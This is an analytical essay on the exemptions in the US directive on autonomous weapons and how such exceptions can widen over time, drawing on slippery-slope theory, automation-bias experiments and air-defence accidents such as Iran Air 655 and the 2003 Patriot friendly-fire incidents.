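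There is strong evidence that the United States was not transparent about how it applied its exemptions. Human Rights Watch cites a Defense Department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The Congressional Research Service also knew of none, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the exemptions had covered every autonomous weapon, whether there had been nothing to review, or whether some weapons had missed a review they needed.

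Criticism of the exemption itself is milder. Human Rights Watch complained that the department distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on equipment mainly by loosening the rules for equipment, but conceded that an exception for urgent defence "may be legitimate". Human Rights Watch also mislabelled the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, when the clause it quotes covers operator-supervised ones.

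The texts contradict some of the other complaints. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore damage to civilian infrastructure that nobody had targeted. But the 2012 and 2023 definitions both include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase missing from the passages Human Rights Watch quotes. An official told campaigners that the aim had been to broaden the definition.

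The campaigners also objected to the removal of the word "control" in several places. An official replied that the department wanted to be technically accurate and that people had confused "control" with "judgment". The example Human Rights Watch gives is about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised people, such as hackers, not about an operator's control over each attack. The 2023 directive still requires protection against interference by unauthorised people.

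The complaint that the testing language became weaker is better founded. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. It may also be more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in a war.

The department's defenders described the revision as a clarification. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Supporters told Breaking Defense that a new flowchart and an advisory working group had turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. The policy did need clarifying. The colonel who said in 2021 that the department lacked authority to take a human out of the loop had cited existing policy, and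 CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong".

The 2023 revision did more than clarify the directive. Most of the directive stayed the same, but the exemption for defending uncrewed craft is a new permission to skip review.

### Creep or open decision?

The first question in the three-question test is why the exception was made, which the 2012 directive never states. The phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks" suggests that the reason was a shortage of time, and Scharre adds that people near the weapon could switch it off. These are the best available reasons to judge the changes against.

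Only one of the two reasons applies to networked defence. The crew still has little time, because a missile arrives just as fast when the interceptor comes from another ship, but they can't walk over and switch the weapon off. Neither reason applies to the defence of uncrewed craft, since the attack need not be urgent and nobody has to be near the weapon.

But both extensions look like open decisions rather than creep. Hicks signed the text and the department published it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) listed the clause on uncrewed craft the same day, and Scharre explained its significance within two weeks. The looser waiver is also an open decision, though it rests on a one-word change that a casual reader would miss. The new wording on human targets did not widen any exception.

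Openness is a low bar, however, and the clause on uncrewed craft would probably fail a test that also required officials to identify and defend each extension. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department attributed the update to new technology, its own reorganisation and a changed security environment, and stressed that the core was unchanged. None of those general reasons explains why a weapon defending an empty boat should skip senior review when the attack is slow. Human Rights Watch's review does not discuss the clause.

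The exceptions could still widen gradually under the 2023 wording. Officials can stretch "local" to cover greater distances, or "defending" to cover attacks on more distant threats, without amending the text.

### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may not last, because President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order seeks to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat, asked the department how it would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians under a rapid revision. The order also requires annual reviews of the directive for the first time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but the 2012 text had a five-year deadline, which the department later removed.

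By early December 2026 there was still no clear public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 wording is the latest known public version. It may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon may have finished a new directive without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

The Pentagon has continued to issue related guidance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, aims to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo in December set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Faster purchasing and a new command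 could each increase the number of weapons for which officials have to decide whether senior review is needed, though neither would by itself change which weapons need it.

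## How a justified exception can widen

A person can accept a navy's use of automatic fire against missiles and still worry that automatic fire against crewed aircraft, or far from anything that needs defending, may then become easier to accept. This is a slippery-slope argument, which the legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will make a decision you oppose. Frederick Schauer's "Slippery Slopes" (1985) calls the acceptable decision the "instant case" and the feared one the "danger case". Here the instant case might be a supervised gun that shoots down missiles near a ship, and the danger case a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles with people in them.

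The argument is a prediction about what people will do, so it can be right even when anyone can see the difference between the two cases. The first step also doesn't have to make the later one certain, only more likely, as Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*.

Regulatory creep is a kind of slippery slope in which nobody with authority openly decides to go further. Most of Volokh's examples of slippery slopes are instead laws and court rulings, which legislators and judges make in public. Officials could also go all the way down a slope by open decisions, and the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed craft may be one such step. Volokh says he did not look closely at administrative and executive decisions, which are the kind that govern weapons, so his mechanisms are hypotheses when applied to the military.

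### The argument and its weak points

Applied to missile defence, the argument has four premises:

1. The exception rests on features that come in degrees, such as speed, distance and the number of targets.
2. Each new case closely resembles the last one that officials accepted.
3. Reviewers compare the new case with the last one, and not with the original reason for the exception.
4. Nobody is in a position to stop the series.

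If all four are true, the exception will eventually cover weapons that no official would have approved at the start. But there is an objection to each.

Some features don't come in degrees. An aircraft either has people inside or it doesn't, even if a radar operator can't tell which. For features that do come in degrees, officials can set a fixed limit, as they do with speed on roads, but fixed limits can look arbitrary. Volokh imagines a court that allows the punishment of racial, sexual and religious insults but no others. Later judges might accept that insults can be punished but not that only those three kinds can be. Similarly, a rule that a weapon may fire automatically only within 10 km is more likely to last if crews can't identify targets beyond that distance than if somebody just picked a round number.

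New cases can also be very different from old ones. A reviewer who has approved automatic fire only against missiles would probably object to including airliners. Volokh thinks judges act similarly, examining a precedent that is far from the others more closely than several that are near each other. This scrutiny protects an exception only until reviewers approve the cases in between. Large drones and uncrewed jets fall somewhere between missiles and airliners, so for a reviewer who has approved those, including airliners is a smaller step.

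Reviewers can also go back to the original reason for an exception if someone wrote it down. Directive 3000.09 gives no reason for exempting supervised defences, so a reviewer has only the wording and whatever earlier decisions the department has kept. The third premise is therefore more plausible than it would be if the directive included the reason.

The fourth premise looks the weakest, because somebody usually can stop the series. A defence secretary can refuse a request, and Congress can withhold the money. American defence leaders stopped LOCAAS, the missile that searched for hidden launchers. The philosopher van der Burg made a general version of this objection in 1991, arguing that if we can stop now, we will also be able to stop later, so we need not stop yet. Volokh replies that different people will make the later decision, and they may be able to stop but not want to. This reply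 has some force in a defence ministry, where the officials who approve the first step have often left by the fifth. But their successors may have learned something in the meantime and be right to go further.

So the argument needs evidence that people will take the later steps. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, illustrates this with the US government's power to tax income. The government could tax it at 100%, but it has no incentive to wreck the economy, so the power to tax is not a slippery slope. The blog also quotes Schauer's warning that many such claims are exaggerated and "deserve to be viewed skeptically". The philosopher LaFollette similarly complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery-slope arguments sway people even when the details are vague or missing. The remedy is to say exactly how one approval would lead to the next.

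### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose a navy allows a ship's defences to fire automatically at fast objects within 10 km. Reviewers will approve any increase of up to 10% over the current limit, and the navy always asks for the full 10%. After n approvals, the limit in kilometres is 10 × 1.1ⁿ.

| Approvals | Limit | Increase over the last limit | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
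| 1 | 11.0 km | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.1 km | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 14.6 km | 10% | 46% |
| 6 | 17.7 km | 10% | 77% |
| 8 | 21.4 km | 10% | 114% |

Eight approvals more than double the limit, since 1.1 to the eighth power is 2.14. The area in which the ship may fire grows with the square of the distance, so it becomes 4.6 times as large.

Reviewers who applied the same 10% rule to the original limit would stop the widening at the second increase. They would approve 11 km but refuse 12.1 km, which is 21% above the original limit. Making each increase smaller is much less effective. At 5% per approval, the limit still doubles, but after fifteen approvals instead of eight.

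The calculation assumes that the increases continue and don't shrink. If each percentage increase were half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the limit would never reach 12.2 km, however many times the navy asked. A long series of approvals therefore doesn't by itself show that an exception has widened much.

The original limit may also have been wrong, or have become wrong. If enemy missiles double in speed, 10 km may be too short a distance to stop them, and a rule against the second step would then block a change the ship needs. The navy would have to argue openly for a new limit, which is slower but lets whoever decides consider the whole increase.

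Reviewers might let each 10% pass because, as Volokh argues, people have little time and save it for big changes. They tend to defer to experts on small ones, and they don't want to look petty or extreme. An official who fought over the eleventh kilometre and then the twelfth would soon be seen that way. Journalists don't help either, because they would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series. But small steps sometimes meet more resistance than a large one. Volokh points out that people who hate every tax rise might be easier to beat once, over an increase from 20% to 40%, than ten times, over increases of two points each.

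### Reasoning by analogy

Lawyers and officials often decide a new case by asking which earlier case it resembles. This is sensible and treats similar weapons alike. But the practice can widen an exception when the person making the comparison remembers what the earlier approvals allowed and forgets their limits.

Volokh finds this in American arguments about intellectual property. Copyright, trademark and a celebrity's right to control the use of their name all restrict what other people may say. Each has its own limits. Copyright, for example, doesn't cover facts or ideas. Yet some judges and commentators have concluded from these laws together that legislatures may create any intellectual property right they like. Volokh argues that each new law reinforces what the laws have in common but not their limits, which differ from law to law.

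Suppose that a defence ministry has allowed three weapons to fire automatically: a ship's gun at missiles, but only on the open sea; a rocket interceptor at rockets, but only those that will land inside a base; and a laser at small drones, but only below a certain height. An official then has to decide whether to approve a robot that guards supply convoys by firing automatically at vehicles that approach too fast. The official approves it because all three earlier approvals allowed automatic fire in self-defence. None of the earlier limits would have fitted a road full of civilian cars, so the new approval leaves them out, and nobody notices.

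Volokh thinks that the first one or two exceptions do little harm to a rule, but that after enough of them people start to treat the exceptions as the rule. He quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 1991 that the requirement for police to get a search warrant had become "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable". Exceptions that share one compelling reason, such as an emergency, do less damage. This counts in favour of the American wording on "time-critical or saturation attacks", which gives most exempt defences something in common that a reviewer can check.

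An analogy can also lead a reviewer to refuse. A reviewer who asks why the ministry limited the gun to the open sea will see at once that a road is different. The decision depends largely on whether the reviewer's file includes the limits and the reasons for them.

### Practice becoming the accepted standard

Analogy still involves someone making a decision, but *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) describes how standards can change without one. Bode and Huelss define norms as standards of appropriateness, meaning shared ideas of what is acceptable, and practices as "patterned ways of doing things". They argue that the way armed forces use a weapon can gradually change what people consider acceptable. This can happen without any government signing a treaty or proposing a new rule, and the practice may be far from general enough to count as customary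 international law.

Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the armed drone. International law doesn't ban drones as a type of weapon, so whether a strike is lawful depends on how a state uses the drone. They argue that having drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, a significant departure from earlier views. This is plausible, but drone use was not the only influence. As they describe, governments also justified the strikes with new readings of the law on self-defence, and other states could reject those public arguments.

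Volokh describes a similar effect of formal rules, the "is-ought heuristic". People with little time or expertise may reasonably take the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is all right. He cites a survey by Sniderman and Piazza in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. One survey on an unrelated subject can't show how officers think about weapons. But Volokh expects the effect to be strongest on complicated questions where people trust the institution and don't already have firm views, and air defence must be such a question for most legislators.

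The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how the same thing can happen inside an organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was supposed to prevent. Engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She thought the managers had followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly broken the rules, but had come to accept more risk.

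In a military version, the crew of an air defence battery must telephone air traffic control before switching to automatic fire. On busy nights the crew skips the call. Nothing goes wrong, new members learn the job without making the call, and after two years the training manual describes it as optional.

People take more reassurance from the safe record than they should. Suppose that skipping the call would lead the battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft on one night in 500. The crew would still have about an 82% chance (0.998 to the power of 100) of getting through 100 nights without an accident. It's also possible that the call never prevented anything and the crew was right to drop it. A record of 100 nights is too short to tell whether skipping the call is dangerous or harmless.

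### A mode that already exists

An exception is easy to widen when the weapon has an automatic mode, because the next use may need only a change of setting. Volokh calls this kind of slippery slope "cost-lowering" and shows that it can happen without anyone changing their mind.

His example is a proposal to put police cameras on streets. He supposes that 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. He also supposes that 30% of each group that wants cameras would vote against them because of the cost. That leaves 14% and 42%, a majority of 56%, so the city installs cameras without face recognition. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. Cost is no longer an objection, so the proposal passes with 60%. If the city had voted on face recognition at the beginning, only 42% would have supported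 it, so the voters who wanted cameras without it helped bring about something they opposed.

Suppose a navy wants its ships in harbour to fire automatically at small boats. A new gun for this would take years and need its own budget, and the plan would probably never get through a committee. But the ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at missiles. The navy only needs a new list of targets in the software, which a contractor can supply in a few weeks.

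Besides making equipment cheaper, a measure can give a government information, experience or legal powers that make a later measure easier, and Volokh advises people to ask whether it will. Every missile the gun tracks produces data for the next version of the software. Crews learn to trust the automatic mode, and engineers learn how to test it.

Extending an existing weapon to new targets can save less than it seems to. A gun that recognises missiles by their speed can't tell an attacker's boat from a fishing boat, and developing a way to do so may cost as much as a new weapon. If the navy tests the new setting properly, the extension also takes more work than changing a setting. Exceptions therefore widen this way most easily where software changes don't lead to new tests.

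### Rivals who get faster

An exception for urgent attacks can come to cover more attacks even if its wording and rationale stay the same, because a rival can make more attacks urgent. For example, if a sea-skimming missile's speed rises from 0.3 to 1 km/s, a ship's warning time falls from 92 seconds to 28.

Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, and each allows automatic fire when it would have less than 30 seconds of warning. The first navy replaces its missiles with faster ones, which would give the second less than 30 seconds. The second therefore leaves its ships in automatic mode whenever the first is in range, and buys fast missiles of its own. Soon both fleets spend most of their time in automatic mode, although neither navy has changed its rule, and each can truthfully say that the other's missiles are the reason.

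The original reason covers every case, so this isn't regulatory creep. It may still be the most dangerous of the mechanisms, because a single error could start a battle between two fleets in automatic mode. A better-worded exception would not prevent that. The navies would have to agree to keep their ships or missiles farther apart, or get more warning from radar aircraft.

A justified exception turns into creep if officials use a rival's speed to excuse something unrelated to it. For example, a fast missile is a reason to shoot down missiles quickly, but a poor reason to let a drone choose its own targets in a raid that planners have prepared for a week. Officials can also overestimate how fast a rival is, or say, without ever timing an attack, that it would be too quick for a person to respond to.

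### Emergency waivers that become routine

Temporary measures often last. Wartime rent control, one of Volokh's examples, creates a group of tenants who benefit from it and want to keep it after the war. A waiver can also last because renewing it takes less work than replacing it.

Imagine that drones start attacking a base and the soldiers need a new automatic gun at once. A senior official waives the usual review for six months. The attacks continue, so the official keeps renewing the waiver. Each request is shorter than the last and cites the one before. After three years, the gun still has not been reviewed, and its supporters argue that its time in service is a reason to exempt it permanently.

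It is hard to object to the first waiver if soldiers might die during a review. Renewals are harder to justify, even if the attacks are as bad as ever. The waiver was granted because there was no time for a review, but after six months officials could have reviewed the gun while soldiers were using it. A long war may justify keeping the gun, but it doesn't explain why nobody has reviewed it.

Waivers can also become routine by spreading from one weapon to another. If the gun reached the base in a month while a similar weapon spent two years in review, later programme offices will have a strong incentive to describe their own needs as urgent, and some of them will be right.

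### Suppliers and crews that depend on it

A new programme gives some people a reason to want it to continue. Volokh's example is spending on prisons and weapons, which increases the number of guards and contractors' employees who may press for more spending. In 1994 California's prison guards gave $425,000 to the state's governor, who supported longer prison sentences that would require more guards. Volokh adds that people who press for more may be sincere, because most of us like to think our work is useful.

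A company that sells an automatic mode for missiles has an interest in selling it for drones and boats. It will also know more about the system than the officials who judge its proposals. But other suppliers, such as firms that make operators' consoles or train crews, benefit when a weapon needs more people.

Dependence inside the armed forces may be harder to reverse. Suppose a navy finds that its automatic guns work well and cuts each gun crew from six to two. Ten years later, an inquiry recommends that a person approve every shot at a slow target. The navy agrees in principle, but two sailors can't keep watch around the clock, and it has closed the school that trained gun crews. The exception is now hard to narrow, and when the navy later buys a gun for slow targets, that gun will have to be automatic too.

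This is a good reason to look at staffing as well as rules. The cut may still have been justified, because it put four fewer sailors at risk per gun and the navy may have had trouble recruiting them.

### What would count as evidence

Each mechanism would leave different traces.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Approvals cite earlier ones but leave out their limits | Reviewers refuse similar cases because the original reason doesn't apply |
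| Practice | Crews change what they do, and manuals or doctrine follow | Orders change first, or commanders correct the crews |
| Existing mode | Weapons with an automatic mode gain new uses sooner than similar weapons without one | Both kinds gain new uses at the same rate |
| Rivals' speed | Warning times fall, and then automatic fire increases | Automatic fire increases where warning times have not changed |
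| Waivers | Officials renew waivers after they have had time for a review | Waivers lapse, or the weapons go through review |
| Dependence | Requests for a wider exception follow staff cuts or come from suppliers | Forces give up the capability when the reason for it ends |

Outsiders can see some of these traces more easily than others. Staff cuts and contracts usually appear in budgets. Approvals and waivers may be secret, and a crew's habits may leave no record unless there is an accident. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the mechanisms involving practice or waivers are operating.

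Even good records may not show that the first exception caused the later ones. Volokh says he would have liked to include case studies, but that it is generally very hard to know whether the second change would have happened without the first. He gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, when the local health commission was restricting cigarette machines, its vice chairwoman said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission passed such a ban in 2000. The first restriction may have led to the ban, but opinion also turned against smoking in many places during those years, and Princeton might have passed the ban without the earlier restriction.

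Navies might have wanted automatic fire against cheap drones even if no one had ever allowed it against missiles. A fair test would compare forces that had an exception for missile defence with similar forces that did not. If both automated their drone defences at the same time, the exception probably made little difference. If the forces with the exception did so years earlier and cited it when approving the change, the case that the exception led to wider automation would be much stronger.

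A first step can also make the next one less likely. Volokh notes that registering guns might energise groups that oppose gun control, or persuade voters that such laws don't work. Similarly, an automatic weapon that shot down a friendly aircraft could reduce support for the next such weapon. Anyone who studies only the exceptions that grew will miss these cases, so Volokh suggests also studying situations where a slippery slope seemed plausible but didn't occur. For weapons, that means looking for exceptions that have stayed as narrow as they began and requests that officials turned down.

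## What happened to the human role in air defence

Air defence is a good place to look for these mechanisms because crews have worked with automatic modes for more than forty years and official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) is the fullest study of this record. It takes the theory that practice can create norms, which Bode co-developed, and applies it to weapons that most people in the debate regard as unproblematic.

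They argue that air defence crews have gone from controlling their weapons to supervising them, and that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations. An operator may formally make the final decision but lack the time or knowledge to exercise real judgement. Upgrades have also automated more of the work, leaving less for the operator to decide. Their most ambitious claim is that states have come to accept this small role as appropriate without announcing or debating it. The evidence about control rooms is much stronger than the evidence that states have adopted a new standard.

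### From aiming the gun to watching it

In the Second World War, a gunner on an American warship followed an attacking plane by hand. The Mark 14 gunsight corrected his aim for the plane's movement, but he chose the target and fired. Faster aircraft and then missiles left gunners less time to do this. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles in 1967, navies wanted guns that could track, choose and fire at targets without a gunner.

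When the Phalanx naval gun is in automatic mode, the sailor only supervises. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even from a Phalanx. In 2023, Watts told a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the gun can engage missiles without immediate human supervision once someone has activated its automatic mode. Both statements can be true if activating that mode counts as authorising whatever the gun does next.

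Patriot operators have more to do. Two or three people sit in a control station and watch symbols on a screen. The software labels each object as an aircraft or a type of missile, based on how it flies and where it came from. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to follow the computer's recommendations. In automatic mode, once an operator has readied the launchers, the system can fire without further human action, and the crew has a few seconds to stop it.

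Aegis divides the work among many specialists in one room. One tries to identify each contact, another reports its height and course, and the captain decides whether to fire. The designers of Aegis never claimed it could tell one type of aircraft from another.

When the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval for every shot holds its fire, but a weapon that the operator can only veto shoots. If ten objects appear at once and the operator has time to judge only seven, the weapon that needs approval won't fire at the other three, and the weapon with a veto will. A slow operator may therefore let a missile through if approval is required, or let the weapon hit an airliner if there is only a veto. Bode and Watts add that approval can turn into a veto in practice, because someone who has seconds to approve a machine's choice may do little more than fail to object.

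### What the catalogue can show

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's upgrades and automated functions and, where they could, its response time and the number of targets it can handle at once, as indirect measures of how much it leaves for a person to do. Five of the close-in weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

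Response time is a poor measure of the human role, though, because it measures how quickly the machine can act, not how long the crew has to decide. If a missile will reach a ship in 92 seconds, a defence that needs six seconds to respond gives the crew more time to decide than one that needs thirty. A fast machine prevents human judgment only if the attack leaves no time to spare or the crew lets the machine fire as soon as it can.

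The catalogue also depends on public material, much of it from manufacturers, who advertise automation to customers. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. They could not see the rules of engagement that decide which mode a crew may use. In his 2023 evidence, Watts acknowledged that open sources cannot firmly establish whether or how armed forces use autonomous functions in any particular system.

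Not every upgrade shrinks the operator's role. An upgrade to the French Crotale gave its crews an infrared camera, so they can see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. By contrast, the designers of India's ballistic missile defence have described a system that may need a person only to abort an interception. The catalogue shows that many weapons could leave a person with only this kind of veto. Bode and Watts examined five accidents to find out what crews actually did.

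### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, the *Stark*, had held his fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and its missiles killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

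The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces this to an operator who picked up a military identification signal, which may have come from a different aircraft. The operator had set the equipment to detect signals at the distance of the airport, and this setting did not change as the airliner moved.

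The second mistake is harder to explain. When the airliner was between 12 and 15 nautical miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, as Aegis had correctly recorded. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat. The aircraft was heading straight for his ship and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

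The inquiry could not account for the misreading. Bode and Watts suspect it came from the way Aegis displayed information. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy plane descending.

Human error was still the main cause. Aegis's sensor data was accurate, and the system did not identify the Airbus as a fighter or decide to shoot. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the *Sides*, received the same data over a link, and its captain held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. Bode and Watts fairly contrast the case with over-reliance on machines, but in one passage they write that the display showed a descent and the crew ignored it. That claim contradicts both the inquiry and their own fuller account.

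It is less clear whether anyone could have caught the error in time. The inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought nobody could double-check every report in battle. Crowe was defending his own service and put most of the blame on Iran. But he wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, such as a change in an aircraft's altitude, before the captain fired.

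He recommended a display that clearly showed whether a contact was climbing or descending, and more work on how Aegis presented information. The Navy then spent seven years researching the human side of the problem and changed parts of the interface. These changes were meant to help people make the decision rather than take it away from them.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot accidents are better evidence for Bode and Watts's argument, because the system was wrong and its crews trusted it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. Another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery's radar.

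Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the software's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

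A person therefore approved the shot, but requiring approval did not change the outcome. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It also listed faults that no operator could have corrected in a minute, including that the battery was operating alone and that the Tornado's identification equipment had problems. The lieutenant could have refused to fire, but had little information to justify doing so. If the track had been a real missile, refusing could have killed the crew.

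The loss of the F-18 seems to have involved even less human judgment. In Scharre's account, the computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew readied the launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it could then fire without further action from the crew.

The Army had left its Patriot crews poorly prepared to supervise the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that it had trained Patriot officers mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Bode and Watts report that the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews because it was confident in the automatic mode. The Army knew that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but kept promising a technical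 fix.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks. It also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

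The same panel judged Patriot a "substantial success". Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, therefore hit friendly aircraft, a rate the Army called unacceptable. This rate is a share of engagements, not a friendly pilot's chance of being shot down. Calculating that chance would require the number of friendly flights that passed within Patriot's range unharmed, which was surely far larger.

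After the accidents, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force before each engagement. This gave people more control, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Training became slightly longer but did not change much, and crews were little better able to judge the system's output.

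Hawley also doubts that a legal requirement for a human decision achieves much. Bode and Watts cite an American law from 1987 that bars certain missile defences from firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined what counts as such a decision, and Hawley thinks the armed forces can meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Bode and Watts apply the law to Patriot, but Congress wrote it for strategic defences that strike missiles early in their flight, so it fits Golden Dome's proposed orbital interceptors much better.

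### How much was human error?

The other two accidents in the study destroyed airliners. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2020 an Iranian crew fired a Tor-M1 missile at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. Much less is known about the role of automation in either case.

| Accident | What the machine got wrong | What people did |
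|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Nothing in the sensor data, but the displays were confusing | Misread the aircraft's height and identity, then fired |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified the jet as a missile | Accepted this and fired |
| F-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Unknown | Fired from a launcher that was probably cut off from its usual radar support |
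| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Unknown | Probably took the airliner for a cruise missile and fired manually |

The entry for Flight 752 rests partly on Iran's own account. An Iranian commander said the operator had been warned of cruise missiles, tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts conclude that the weapon was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have mistaken one for the other.

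So only the two Patriot accidents clearly began with a mistake by the machine. Bode and Watts reply that "human error" is a convenient label because it blames the person at the bottom of the hierarchy for a system that gave them ten seconds and a symbol on a screen. They are right, and better displays might have saved Flight 655. But people make the same mistake without automation to mislead them. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after following it, though Bode and Watts list it as a similar case.

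### Experiments on trusting the machine

Accidents don't reveal how often people defer to a machine, because crews that correctly overrule one rarely make the news. Experiments can measure this, but the volunteers are seldom soldiers and are not under fire.

In an earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked more than 500 people to play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which it was. A robot gave randomly generated advice, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

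The result applies only partly to a control room. The images passed so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt their memories, and deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been right nine times out of ten. The experiment shows that people give weight to advice from a source that hasn't proved reliable. A Patriot crew has the harder job of noticing rare mistakes by a system that is usually right.

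In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short course on a new weapon could leave them more trusting than no course. This makes the Army's decision to cut Patriot training look worse, and suggests that slightly longer training was a weak remedy.

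### A standard nobody announced?

Overtrust among crews falls far short of showing that states have quietly accepted a lower standard of human control, and some of the acceptance was public. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots stated that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, attack munitions instead of people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts have a good answer to the last reason, since an override helps little if the person has no time to use it, but they are disagreeing about a standard that campaigners stated openly.

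The accidents aren't good examples of regulatory creep either. In 2003 Patriot's software misclassified friendly jets as missiles. No official had extended the automatic mode to those jets, so the exception failed without widening. The cuts to training come closer to creep, because the human role shrank for 12 years while the rules still relied on a competent supervisor. But after the accidents the Army took authority away from both the machine and its crew, which is the opposite of a steady widening of the exception.

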